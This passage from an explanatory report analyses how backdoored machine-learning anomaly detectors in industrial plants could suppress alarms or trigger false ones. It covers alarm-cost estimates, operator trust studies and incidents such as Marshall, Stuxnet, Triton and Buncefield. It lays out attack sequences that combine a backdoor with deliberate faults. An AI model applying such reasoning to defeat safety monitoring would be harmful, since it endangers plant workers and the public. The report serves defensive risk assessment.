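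A larger share of alerts was correct at a real utility than at the made-up plant. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluated a pilot system in Cincinnati that monitored water quality at 15 stations in the distribution network. An event detection program called CANARY looked for unusual patterns in 69 streams of sensor data. About 5 percent of its alerts corresponded to real incidents of unusual water quality, though none involved contamination. The share was higher partly because unusual water quality was much more common than one hour a year.

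Over more than two years of tuning, alerts fell from 154 in the first month of the evaluation to 19 in the last, as the sensors and software improved. With the final settings, the average was about 15 a month. An attacker who triggered ten false alarms a day would add about 300 a month, nearly twice the first month's total. If 5 percent of the original alerts were real, the share of real alerts would fall from one in 20 to roughly one in 400.

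### Alarm-rate benchmarks

Process plants already have benchmarks for how many alarms an operator can handle. The best known are in ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them in one table, using the guide's third edition. (The fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced it.)

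| Measure for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

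Many control rooms have little capacity for extra alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles with a median of 1.77 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and a mean of 2.3. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 refining and petrochemical consoles met the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes. Another quarter had between one and two, so roughly four in ten had more than two.

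The median console would need about 33 more alarms a day to exceed an average of two per ten minutes. Ten more, spread evenly, would raise the ten-minute average by only 0.07 alarms. They would be barely noticeable at a plant with thousands of alarms a day, as Chemical Engineering describes.

A small number of triggered alarms is much more disruptive when they arrive close together. If a console normally receives one alarm every ten minutes, ten triggered alarms in one such period bring the total to 11, which counts as a flood. Two ten-minute floods take up about 1.4 percent of a day, so 20 alarms a day, timed this way, would exceed the limit of 1 percent.

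The detector's design determines whether an attacker can flood the operator with false alarms. If the detector shows one alarm for the whole plant and keeps it on, the operator receives only one alarm however long the trigger lasts. A flood requires separate alarms for different sensors, or an alarm that repeatedly switches on and off. Operators can shelve a troublesome alarm, which suppresses it for a limited time, but they may then miss a real anomaly.

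The benchmarks are also based on the assumption that an alarm takes about ten minutes to handle. An alert that requires a two-hour site investigation can occupy staff for as long as a dozen such alarms. In Cincinnati, even 15 alerts a month were far more than the planners had expected, although the utility found the number sustainable.

### What the alarms cost

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* names disruption and unnecessary diagnostics and maintenance as the harms of false alarms, without putting a price on them. The annual cost can be estimated as

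*C* = *N* × [*h* × *w* + *q* × *M* + *s* × (*R* + *t* × *V*)] + *D*

The Cincinnati pilot provides figures for several of these terms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Triggered alarms in a year | 52 to 3,650, depending on the attacker |
| *h* | Hours to investigate one alarm | 0.075 to 0.25 for a routine check, 2.0 to 3.2 for a full investigation |
| *w* | Labour cost per hour | $50 to $100 (assumed) |
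| *q* | Share of alarms that lead to needless maintenance | 1 to 10% (assumed) |
| *M* | Cost of one maintenance job | About $630 |
| *s* | Share of alarms that cause a shutdown | Zero if operators only check the alarm |
| *R*, *t*, *V* | Restart cost, hours of lost output and value of that output per hour | Depends on the plant |
| *D* | Cost of switching the detector off or raising its threshold | Depends on the harm it would have prevented |

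In the EPA evaluation, routine checks took between one and 23 minutes, with a median of 4.5, and the average was under 15 minutes by the end of the pilot. No routine alert led to a full investigation, so EPA used drills and an exercise to measure how long one would take. Those took 118 to 191 minutes, much of it spent inspecting the site.

The table below applies these times to different numbers of triggered alarms. It counts one person per investigation, so it understates the labour when several people take part.

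| Triggered alarms | Median check (4.5 minutes) | Longer check (15 minutes) | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 4 hours a year | 13 hours | 102–166 hours |
| One a day | 27 hours | 91 hours | 718–1,162 hours |
| Ten a day | 274 hours | 913 hours | 7,178–11,619 hours |

*Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* reports that staff spent about seven hours a month investigating invalid alerts. An attacker who triggered one false alarm a day could double that work, even if each check took only 15 minutes. Fully investigating ten a day would occupy at least four full-time employees, so the utility would almost certainly stop investigating every alarm fully.

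The maintenance figure is a rough substitute for the cost of a needless repair visit. According to Water Research Foundation (2019) slides, routine upkeep takes three hours per month, including a lot of travel, and costs $7,600 per station per year, which works out to about $630 per month.

If one alarm were triggered a day and each check took 15 minutes, investigation would cost about $4,600 to $9,100 a year and needless maintenance $2,300 to $23,000, for a total of roughly $7,000 to $32,000. Ten alarms a day would cost $70,000 to $320,000. Running the entire Cincinnati warning system cost $308,328 a year, of which $155,641 was labour. Those prices are more than a decade old, and the upper estimate depends heavily on the assumption that one alarm in ten leads to a repair visit.

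The cost of a spurious shutdown could quickly exceed all of this. For power plants, the restart cost *R* includes start-up fuel, auxiliary power, chemicals, extra staff, lost efficiency and wear (Kumar, 2020, *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*). Each stop and restart puts boilers, steam lines and turbines through large changes in temperature and pressure, so the owner needs additional maintenance and has to carry out overhauls sooner.

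Much of that cost comes years after the alarm. Kumar gives the example of an older plant that used to start three to six times a year and now starts 50 times. Components may fail after two to six years. A few spurious shutdowns would do much less damage, but each would still shorten the equipment's life. Intertek APTECH notes that even plants designed for quick starts are expensive to stop and restart.

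The plant also loses output while it is down. If a 300-megawatt unit stops and replacement power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than the unit's own, each hour of downtime costs $6,000. Spending 15 minutes a day checking one false alarm costs about that much over a year. This difference is a strong financial reason to keep detectors advisory.

The last term, *D*, is the hardest to estimate. It can be written as

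*D* = *a* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *H*

where *a* is the number of harmful anomalies a year, *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the detector's recall before and after the change, and *H* is the average harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. If engineers switch the detector off, *r*₁ is zero.

In EPA's simulations, CANARY raised an alert in 643 of the 737 contamination incidents that the stations could have detected, which gives an *r*₀ of 87 percent. If we assume that one such incident happens every hundred years and that an alert would prevent $10 million of harm, switching CANARY off would cost an average of $87,000 a year. That is more than a year of checks and repairs would cost at one false alarm a day.

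Raising the detector's threshold would reduce protection less than switching it off if the detector still caught the most serious anomalies. Engineers could estimate how many more attacks it would miss by measuring recall at the old and new thresholds, provided they have recorded or simulated attacks to test with.

If a backdoor led a utility to switch off its detector for a few weeks, the gap could look like ordinary downtime. In Cincinnati, the event detection system was unavailable for 3,795 hours during the evaluation, about 17 percent of the time, partly because staff had turned it off for maintenance or troubleshooting.

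## How operators respond to false and missing alarms

The harm a backdoored detector can do depends partly on how operators respond to its alarms and its silence. Researchers who study warning systems call these responses compliance and reliance. Operators comply when they act on an alarm, for example by checking a tank. They rely on the detector when they take its silence to mean that all is well and attend to other work.

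Ideally, operators' compliance (acting on alarms) would depend on the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) would depend on the share of silent periods that are normal. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Experiments broadly support this pattern, but in some, false alarms reduced both.

### A laboratory comparison

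Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that gave spoken alerts. Students with an imperfect aid knew in advance which kind of error it would make.

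| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Detection score (d′) | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score d′ measures how well a person distinguishes failures from normal trials, and higher is better. Students whose aid gave false alarms scored lower and reacted more slowly than students with no aid. Even when an alert was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. They still accepted 93 percent of true alerts, so they were probably checking the gauge before responding.

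Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every true alert and responded in 0.37 seconds. But they relied on the aid much less, accepting its silence in only 5 percent of the failures it missed.

The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet they followed the target worse than students without an aid, even before the first alert in a trial. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. One explanation they offer is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and then lose trust in the aid as a whole.

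The evidence for this effect on reliance is weaker than it looks. That aid gave an alert in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alert that was almost certain to come. Operators in a plant where days pass between alarms would not have that reason to keep checking.

Other experiments found different relationships between compliance and reliance. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* describes two earlier drone simulations in which the two were relatively independent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, but performed better on their other task. The effect of false alarms on compliance is therefore the better-supported finding.

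### When people ignore alarms

People may also stop responding to some alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms they expected, and the rest used an all-or-none strategy.

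If people who match in this way cannot tell which alarms are real, they ignore real and false ones at the same rate. The probability that an anomaly leads to a response is then

P(response | anomaly) = recall × *s*

where *s* is the share of alarms that are real. For a detector with a recall of 0.9, this probability is about 0.68 when three-quarters of alarms are real and about 0.23 when a quarter are.

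Matching is a poor strategy when checks cost far less than missed anomalies. Under the assumptions of the Cincinnati cost example, a 15-minute check costs at most $25 and a timely alert prevents $10 million of harm. Checking every alarm would then pay off even if only one in 400,000 were real, as long as staff had the time.

Matching probably does not continue at the very low values of *s* typical of industrial detectors. Staff in Cincinnati kept investigating alerts when only about 5 percent were real incidents. Only 56 percent of the alerts shown to Dixon and colleagues' students were true, yet the students accepted far more of the true alerts than matching would predict. The students could check the gauge, which may matter more than how often the aid was right.

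### Air traffic controllers

A field study of American air traffic control found no cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

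That is stronger evidence about professionals than a student experiment, but it has limits. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that the data came from only five facilities, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Controllers also watch for conflicts as part of their normal work and can see the aircraft on their screens. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less.

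An operator who receives an alarm from a learned detector may not be able to tell whether it is real by glancing at the tank level, because each reading may look normal by itself.

False alerts can also be much more common than in the field study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so they may have counted some ignored true alerts as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. Controllers in the field study showed no cry-wolf effect when 45 percent of alerts were false,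 but this is weak evidence of how controllers behave when 99 percent are false.

### Recent research on AI alerts

No published experiment appears to have tested how process operators respond to a backdoored detector. Recent studies of other AI systems are useful mainly for questioning older assumptions and finding better measurements.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) questions whether false alarms always do more damage than misses. Most earlier experiments used difficult detection tasks. In one study where people could easily see both kinds of error, the two affected trust about equally. On a train, a false alarm may cause only a delay, whereas missing a person on the track could be fatal.

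The train study also cites a fault-detection experiment in which an AI system missed a fault and highlighted a healthy area at the same time. This combined error did more harm than the sum of the two errors made separately. The wrong-location attack on power grids resembles this combined error, so it may be worse than its separate effects suggest.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured misplaced trust in an AI system that detects attacks on drones. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after seeing the system's advice, which shows how often people abandoned a correct decision after the system gave wrong advice. A plant could run the same test by simulating an overflow for which the detector raises no alarm.

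### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from the British safety regulator, reports that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the screens did not give an adequate overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

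The alarms at Milford Haven came during a real emergency, so the accident is evidence about overload rather than distrust built up by false alarms. An attacker could overload operators similarly by triggering a flood of false alarms during a real fault. But most of the Milford Haven alarms came from an ordinary control system in a disturbed plant, and a backdoor in a single detector would rarely produce as many.

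### Marshall, 2010

*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a crude-oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in the final minute of a planned shutdown. Operators at a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, received correct leak alarms but attributed them to other causes for more than 17 hours.

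Their leak-detection software relied on a kind of residual, the difference between measured flows and those expected from a hydraulic model. It was unreliable during column separation, when a pocket of vapour interrupts the liquid in the pipe. Both a rupture and column separation can cause low pressure and a mismatch between the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line.

| Time, 25–26 July | Event | Staff's explanation |
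|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts and three alarms appear | Effects of the shutdown |
| 6:03 p.m. | A severe leak alarm appears, then clears | Column separation |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | Staff restart the line and receive repeated leak alarms | Column separation |
| 6:35 a.m. | An analyst calls the alarm "false" and a supervisor suggests trying again | Column separation |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Staff restart the line again and receive more leak alarms | Column separation |
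| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to walk the line | A computer or instrument fault |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | Rupture |

The two restarts lasted about an hour and a half in total and pumped roughly 683,000 gallons of oil into the broken pipe, 81 percent of the spill. The clean-up cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

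The staff passed the alarms to an analyst whose job was to assess them, and his explanation shaped everyone's later decisions. During the first restart, the operator suspected that the line had either drained or sprung a leak. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had taken in only 71,062 gallons since the restart. After the second attempt, the operator told a colleague, "Something about this feels wrong."

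Misplaced trust in a cleared alarm and a lack of phone calls also contributed. The first leak alarm cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow of oil, and the two operators on duty then stopped worrying about the low pressure. The operator who took over that evening said nobody had told him about the alarms. The next morning, the regional manager took the lack of phone calls from the public as a sign that there was no rupture, but residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening.

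The staff had learned from experience to expect a harmless cause. One analyst told investigators that about three in five of his calls in a typical shift were due to column separation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* cites pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz, who estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false.

This line's record should have made the staff more suspicious. Only three of its leak alarms in the previous year had been attributed to column separation, and none of those were near Marshall, where the land is relatively flat. The staff seem to have relied on their general experience of leak alarms in a place where the usual explanation was unlikely.

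The NTSB concluded that repeated alarms from column separation had affected the staff's ability to interpret the alarms at Marshall. It also blamed poor teamwork, limited training and inconsistent procedures, so how much of the delay came from earlier false alarms is unknown. In 1991, staff at the same company had mistaken a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and instrument error. The company then introduced a rule to shut down after ten minutes of unexplained readings, but during the first restart at Marshall the staff used a draft procedure that let them run the line for longer.

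### How an attacker could exploit these responses

A suppression backdoor exploits operators' reliance on the detector. The detector works almost normally for months, and operators learn that the plant is usually healthy when there is no alarm. But when anomalies are rare, that is poor evidence that the detector works. In the earlier example of one anomalous hour a year, the plant would be healthy in about 99.999 percent of the hours without an alarm if the detector had a recall of 0.9, and in about 99.99 percent if it caught nothing.

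Operators could therefore come to trust a detector that has never caught an anomaly. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a plant operator may never hear about a missed anomaly that caused no damage. Students with the miss-prone aid caught most failures because they knew it would miss some. Those with the perfect aid never encountered a miss, so the experiment does not show how people react when an aid that has long been correct first misses a failure.

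A false-alarm backdoor exploits compliance. Besides prompting engineers to raise the threshold, repeated false alarms might make staff respond more slowly or mute the detector. The attacker could then start a real attack without suppressing any alarms. Marshall shows that this can work even if staff don't mute the system, because they may keep investigating its alarms and still dismiss them.

The plan could also backfire, because a burst of unexplained alarms might make operators watch the raw readings more closely for a while, as the students in Dixon and colleagues' study seem to have done. An attacker would then have to act after the extra attention faded but before engineers repaired or retrained the detector. No experiment shows whether such a period would exist or how long it would last.

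| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A backdoored detector seems to work normally without its trigger | Measured in several studies, although recall fell noticeably on water data |
| Operators stop checking because the detector has been reliable | Plausible, but not tested with a backdoor |
| False alarms make people respond less often or more slowly | Shown in student experiments, but not in the air traffic study |
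| Staff dismiss a true alarm because they expect a harmless cause | Happened at Marshall, along with other failures |
| Triggered false alarms lead staff to mute the detector | Inferred |
| An attacker waits for this and then causes a real event | Inferred, with no known case |

Plants could check their alarm logs for signs that operators have lost trust in a detector. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether operators' behaviour, such as how many alarms they silence and how quickly they react, can predict correct responses. If operators began silencing more alarms from one detector, managers would at least know that staff no longer find it useful, whatever the cause.

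### Compromised or badly tuned?

Operators on shift could probably tell that a detector raises too many false alarms, but not that someone had tampered with it. They see the alarm and the readings, and either a backdoor or a bad threshold can cause a false alarm.

The pattern over many alarms is more informative. If a threshold is too low, many alarms should have residuals only slightly above it, and they should occur in a variety of operating conditions. False alarms from a backdoor should cluster around the trigger, perhaps with large residuals. If a pump configuration is in use 1 percent of the time, and false alarms are independent of it and of each other, the chance that three in a row occur during it is one in a million.

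A cluster of false alarms under one plant configuration would show that the configuration matters, but not that an attacker chose it, because a detector trained on data without that configuration could fail in the same way. False alarms also tend to come in groups, so three in one afternoon would be much weaker evidence that the configuration matters than three in different months.

A suppression backdoor gives operators even less information. They would have to discover the anomaly some other way, such as from a gauge, a fixed alarm or a phone call from outside, and then ask why the detector had missed it. A single miss is weak evidence of a backdoor, but repeated misses in the same operating state would be a good reason to examine the model.

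Engineers who find an innocent explanation for an alarm may still miss its real cause. At Marshall, the leak-detection software did not account for closed valves at a pump station, which made its alarms less credible during the first restart. The analyst corrected this error, but the pipe was still broken. If a detector has a backdoor, engineers might find a worn sensor or a seasonal change that explains some of the false alarms, and stop looking before they find the backdoor.

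## From a missed anomaly to physical damage

A detector's failure to raise an alarm leads to physical damage only if something also goes wrong in the process and the other safeguards fail or act too late. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes a US government analysis that makes a similar point about safety systems. Because these systems do not control the process, weakening one will not disrupt a plant that is running normally. It could be very damaging, though, when combined with an attack on the process.

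### Layers of protection

Engineers call these safeguards layers of protection. For a storage tank that is filling too high, they act in roughly this order:

| Layer | What it does | Effect of a suppression backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The PLC stops the inlet pump at the set point | None |
| Operator alarm | An alarm sounds and an operator closes a valve | The warning may be late or missing |
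| Safety instrumented system | A separate sensor and separate logic close a separate valve | None |
| Relief device | An overflow pipe or relief valve releases the excess | None |
| Containment | A wall around the tank, called a bund, holds the spill | None |

The Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body of regulators, companies and trade unions, set out rules for what counts as a layer of protection in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). A layer must be effective, auditable, and independent of the other layers and of the initial fault. To be effective, it must detect the hazard, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm without an operator and a working valve is therefore only part of a layer, and so is an anomaly detector that only sends a message.

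Under these rules, an alarm doesn't count if it relies on the gauge whose failure caused the problem. A learned detector has a partial advantage because it compares many readings, so it may detect that one gauge is inconsistent with the others. But if the false data comes from a controller that supplies most of the detector's readings, the detector has few independent readings to check that data against.

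The fixed alarms still work without the detector, so part of the alarm layer remains. When a tank is overfilling, the detector's main contribution may be a warning before the level reaches the fixed limit.

### How much time an alarm gives

Suppose a tank has a floor area *A* of 2 square metres and 0.6 metres of free height *h* above the water. A valve sticks open, and the net inflow *Q* is 1.2 cubic metres an hour. The time until the tank overflows is

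*t* = *A* × *h* / *Q* = 2 × 0.6 / 1.2 = 1 hour

The level rises by one centimetre a minute. If the detector raises an alarm after five minutes, the operator has 55 minutes left. Checking the alarm might take 15 minutes and closing a valve by hand another ten, so filling would stop after half an hour, with 30 centimetres to spare.

If no alarm sounds, the tank overflows after an hour and then loses 20 litres a minute. If nobody notices the overflow for another four hours, the spill reaches 4.8 cubic metres.

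The alarm helps only if detecting the fault and responding to it take less than *t* in total. If the inflow were ten times greater, the tank would overflow after six minutes. An alarm at five minutes would then leave only one minute to respond, so a backdoor that suppressed it would make almost no difference.

Infrequent readings can also use up the time operators have to respond. If readings arrive every 15 minutes, as in the BATADAL data, a rule requiring three anomalous readings in a row would raise the alarm 30 to 45 minutes after the fault. A full investigation like those in the Cincinnati drills, which took two to three hours, would end long after the overflow, so operators would have to close the valve before investigating.

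The attacker also needs the backdoor to keep working for the whole hour, which is 60 readings at one a minute. If the trigger failed independently on 5 percent of readings and a single flagged reading raised an alarm, the chance of no alarm during the hour would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. If the alarm required three flagged readings in a row, that chance would be about 99 percent.

### How often the layers fail together

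Engineers estimate the frequency of accidents by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails:

*F* = *f* × *P*(alarm response fails) × *P*(safety system fails)

In this example, a dangerous fault happens once in ten years, the alarm response fails one time in ten and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The example omits relief devices and containment for simplicity.

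| Situation | Faults per year | Alarm fails | Safety system fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers in service | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| Alarm lost | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| Safety system lost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | One in 100 years |
| Both lost | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | One in 10 years |

If each tank has one accident per 10,000 years on average, a company with 1,000 such tanks would have an accident about once a decade, or once a year if all of them lost their alarms.

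The first two inputs are close to the most favourable values that the British guidance allows, so a real plant could easily do worse. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of Layer of Protection Analysis*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) explain that analysts may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.0876 a year, or about one failure in 11 years, for an ordinary control system. They may credit an alarm sent through that system with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most.

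For accidental faults, a backdoor matters less than the second row suggests, because the alarm fails only when the trigger is present. If the trigger is present 1 percent of the time and a fault is equally likely at any moment, the alarm response fails with a probability of

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109

That gives about one accident every 9,200 years, hardly different from one every 10,000. The real increase in accidents would probably be larger, since the backdoored detectors in the water experiments also missed more anomalies even when the trigger was absent. Even so, a suppression backdoor is mainly dangerous when someone combines it with a deliberate fault.

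### Why an attack breaks the calculation

When an attacker causes the fault deliberately, the frequency *f* of one stuck valve every ten years no longer applies, and the relevant figure is the probability that one attempt succeeds. If both layers are in service and fail only by chance, that probability is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. Suppressing the alarm raises it to one in 100. An attacker who also disables the safety system succeeds every time, unless a relief device or the bund prevents the harm.

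The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. The general rule for two failures is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*)

and *P*(*B* given *A*) can be far higher than *P*(*B*).

Chambers and Pearson found this mistake in a real safety study. One operator read a tank gauge and a second checked the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each operator an error probability of one in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get a combined probability of one in a million. But people who work together tend to make related errors. If the second operator missed half of the first one's errors, the combined probability would be one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

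An intruder creates such a dependence deliberately. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to use it to reach the detector, the alarm settings and the safety controllers. A failure probability of one in 100 measures how often the safety equipment breaks, not how hard it is to attack. An attacker can also strike while staff have the safety system out of service for maintenance.

### Stuxnet

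Stuxnet is malware that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner reconstructs two separate attacks from its code.

The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of the plant's protection system, which isolates failing centrifuges and releases excess gas pressure. The malicious code attacked only when a specific combination of process conditions occurred, which served the same purpose as a backdoor's trigger. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the software alarms received normal readings.

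Meanwhile, the code closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The pressure should have opened exhaust valves, but they stayed shut, probably because the malware had falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors. One program thus caused the fault, silenced the alarms and disabled the protection, a combination that is extremely unlikely under the layer calculation.

The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and was much simpler. It suspended the controller's normal program, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating and remained at their usual level. Langner points out that most accounts wrongly describe this as replaying recorded values. The attack did not interfere with the protection system. Staff without their protective headsets on could have heard 164 centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and speed up again.

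A learned detector that relied on those controllers would have received the same false values, so the attackers would not have needed to backdoor it. Exact repetition every 21 seconds might have exposed the earlier attack, because real sensor noise doesn't repeat. But an autoencoder that examines one moment at a time would not flag any single row of a genuine recording. Stuxnet is good evidence that attackers can falsify readings at their source while they damage equipment, but it involved no learned detector, so it isn't evidence of how well a backdoor would work.

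How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10 percent of the plant's centrifuges could fail in a normal year, and Langner cautions that the 2009 problems could have had another cause. Because centrifuges often broke anyway, sabotage was harder to recognise, much as a detector's ordinary misses would help hide a suppression backdoor.

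### Triton

In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to attack the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network through the operational network to the safety controllers and changed the software in the controllers' memory. This gave them complete remote control of the system designed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

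Fortune (2022) reports that the plant's work involved sulphur, which can cause an explosion if the operator doesn't regulate it properly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* (2022) alleges that the attackers designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. The allegations come from an indictment, and no court had ruled on them when the department published them.

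The attack failed because of errors in the malware. Several safety controllers detected a fault and put the plant into a safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* explains that the controllers' redundant processors compared their program code, which failed a validation check. The security company FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut down the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

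The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns, and the FBI dates the use of the malware to June and August. If the shutdowns match those dates, the plant did not expel the intruders after the first one. After the August attack, they broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

If the malware had worked, the plant would have moved to the third row of the table, with one accident in 100 years. The FBI notes that physical damage would still have required the plant to enter an unsafe state, and no public evidence shows that the attackers tried to cause one. A suppression backdoor would have helped them further by also removing the alarm. The check that exposed Triton compared program code, which a detector trained on pressures and flows would never receive. The incident didn't involve a process anomaly that a detector missed.

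### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank accidentally overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. *Buncefield*, the official account by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes a gauge with three alarms and an independent switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50 p.m., 10 December | A delivery of petrol into the tank begins |
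| 3:05 a.m., 11 December | The gauge sticks and its reading stays constant while the tank fills |
| 5:37 a.m. | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 6:01 a.m. | An employee presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

All three alarms used the stuck gauge, so none of them could sound. The independent switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The same contractor maintained the gauge, so the alarms and the switch shared a weakness even without an attacker.

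More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. The bunds then leaked fuel and firefighting foam, which polluted the groundwater. An intact bund would have limited the pollution but could not have prevented the explosion, because the vapour spread over its wall.

A detector that compared the tank's level with the incoming flow could have warned the staff up to two and a half hours before the overflow. But the supervisors had no access to the flow readings for that pipeline, so a detector installed at the depot might not have had them either.

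The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff did not always log the fault. A detector trained on data from those months that was presumed normal could have learned to treat a constant reading during filling as normal, even if nobody had deliberately poisoned the data.

According to the European Commission Joint Research Centre, the gauging system already had a simpler tool, an alarm for when a tank's level did not move as the operator intended, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank. Buncefield therefore supports the case for comparing readings with each other, though not for a learned detector in particular.

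### When a false alarm triggers automatic action

Unlike a missed anomaly, a false alarm can start the damage itself if the detector controls equipment.

The SANS Institute distinguishes two ways to misuse a safety system: causing a needless shutdown and preventing a necessary one. The first can be easy. In Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye*, Langner points out that an attacker can stop a plant by creating a condition that triggers a shutdown, without attacking the safety system itself. If a detector can shut down the plant, a backdoor that causes false alarms provides such a condition.

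A shutdown is usually safe but expensive. MITRE records that operations paused for more than a week in the Triton case. Engineers design a safety system's shutdown around the hazards of a particular process, but a detector that simply stops whichever machine gave an abnormal reading may not account for those hazards. For example, a false alarm that stops a cooling pump while a heater stays on creates an emergency.

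At Buncefield, pressing the fire alarm automatically started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the petrol vapour covering the site. The alarm was true, but starting the pump was the wrong response in those conditions.

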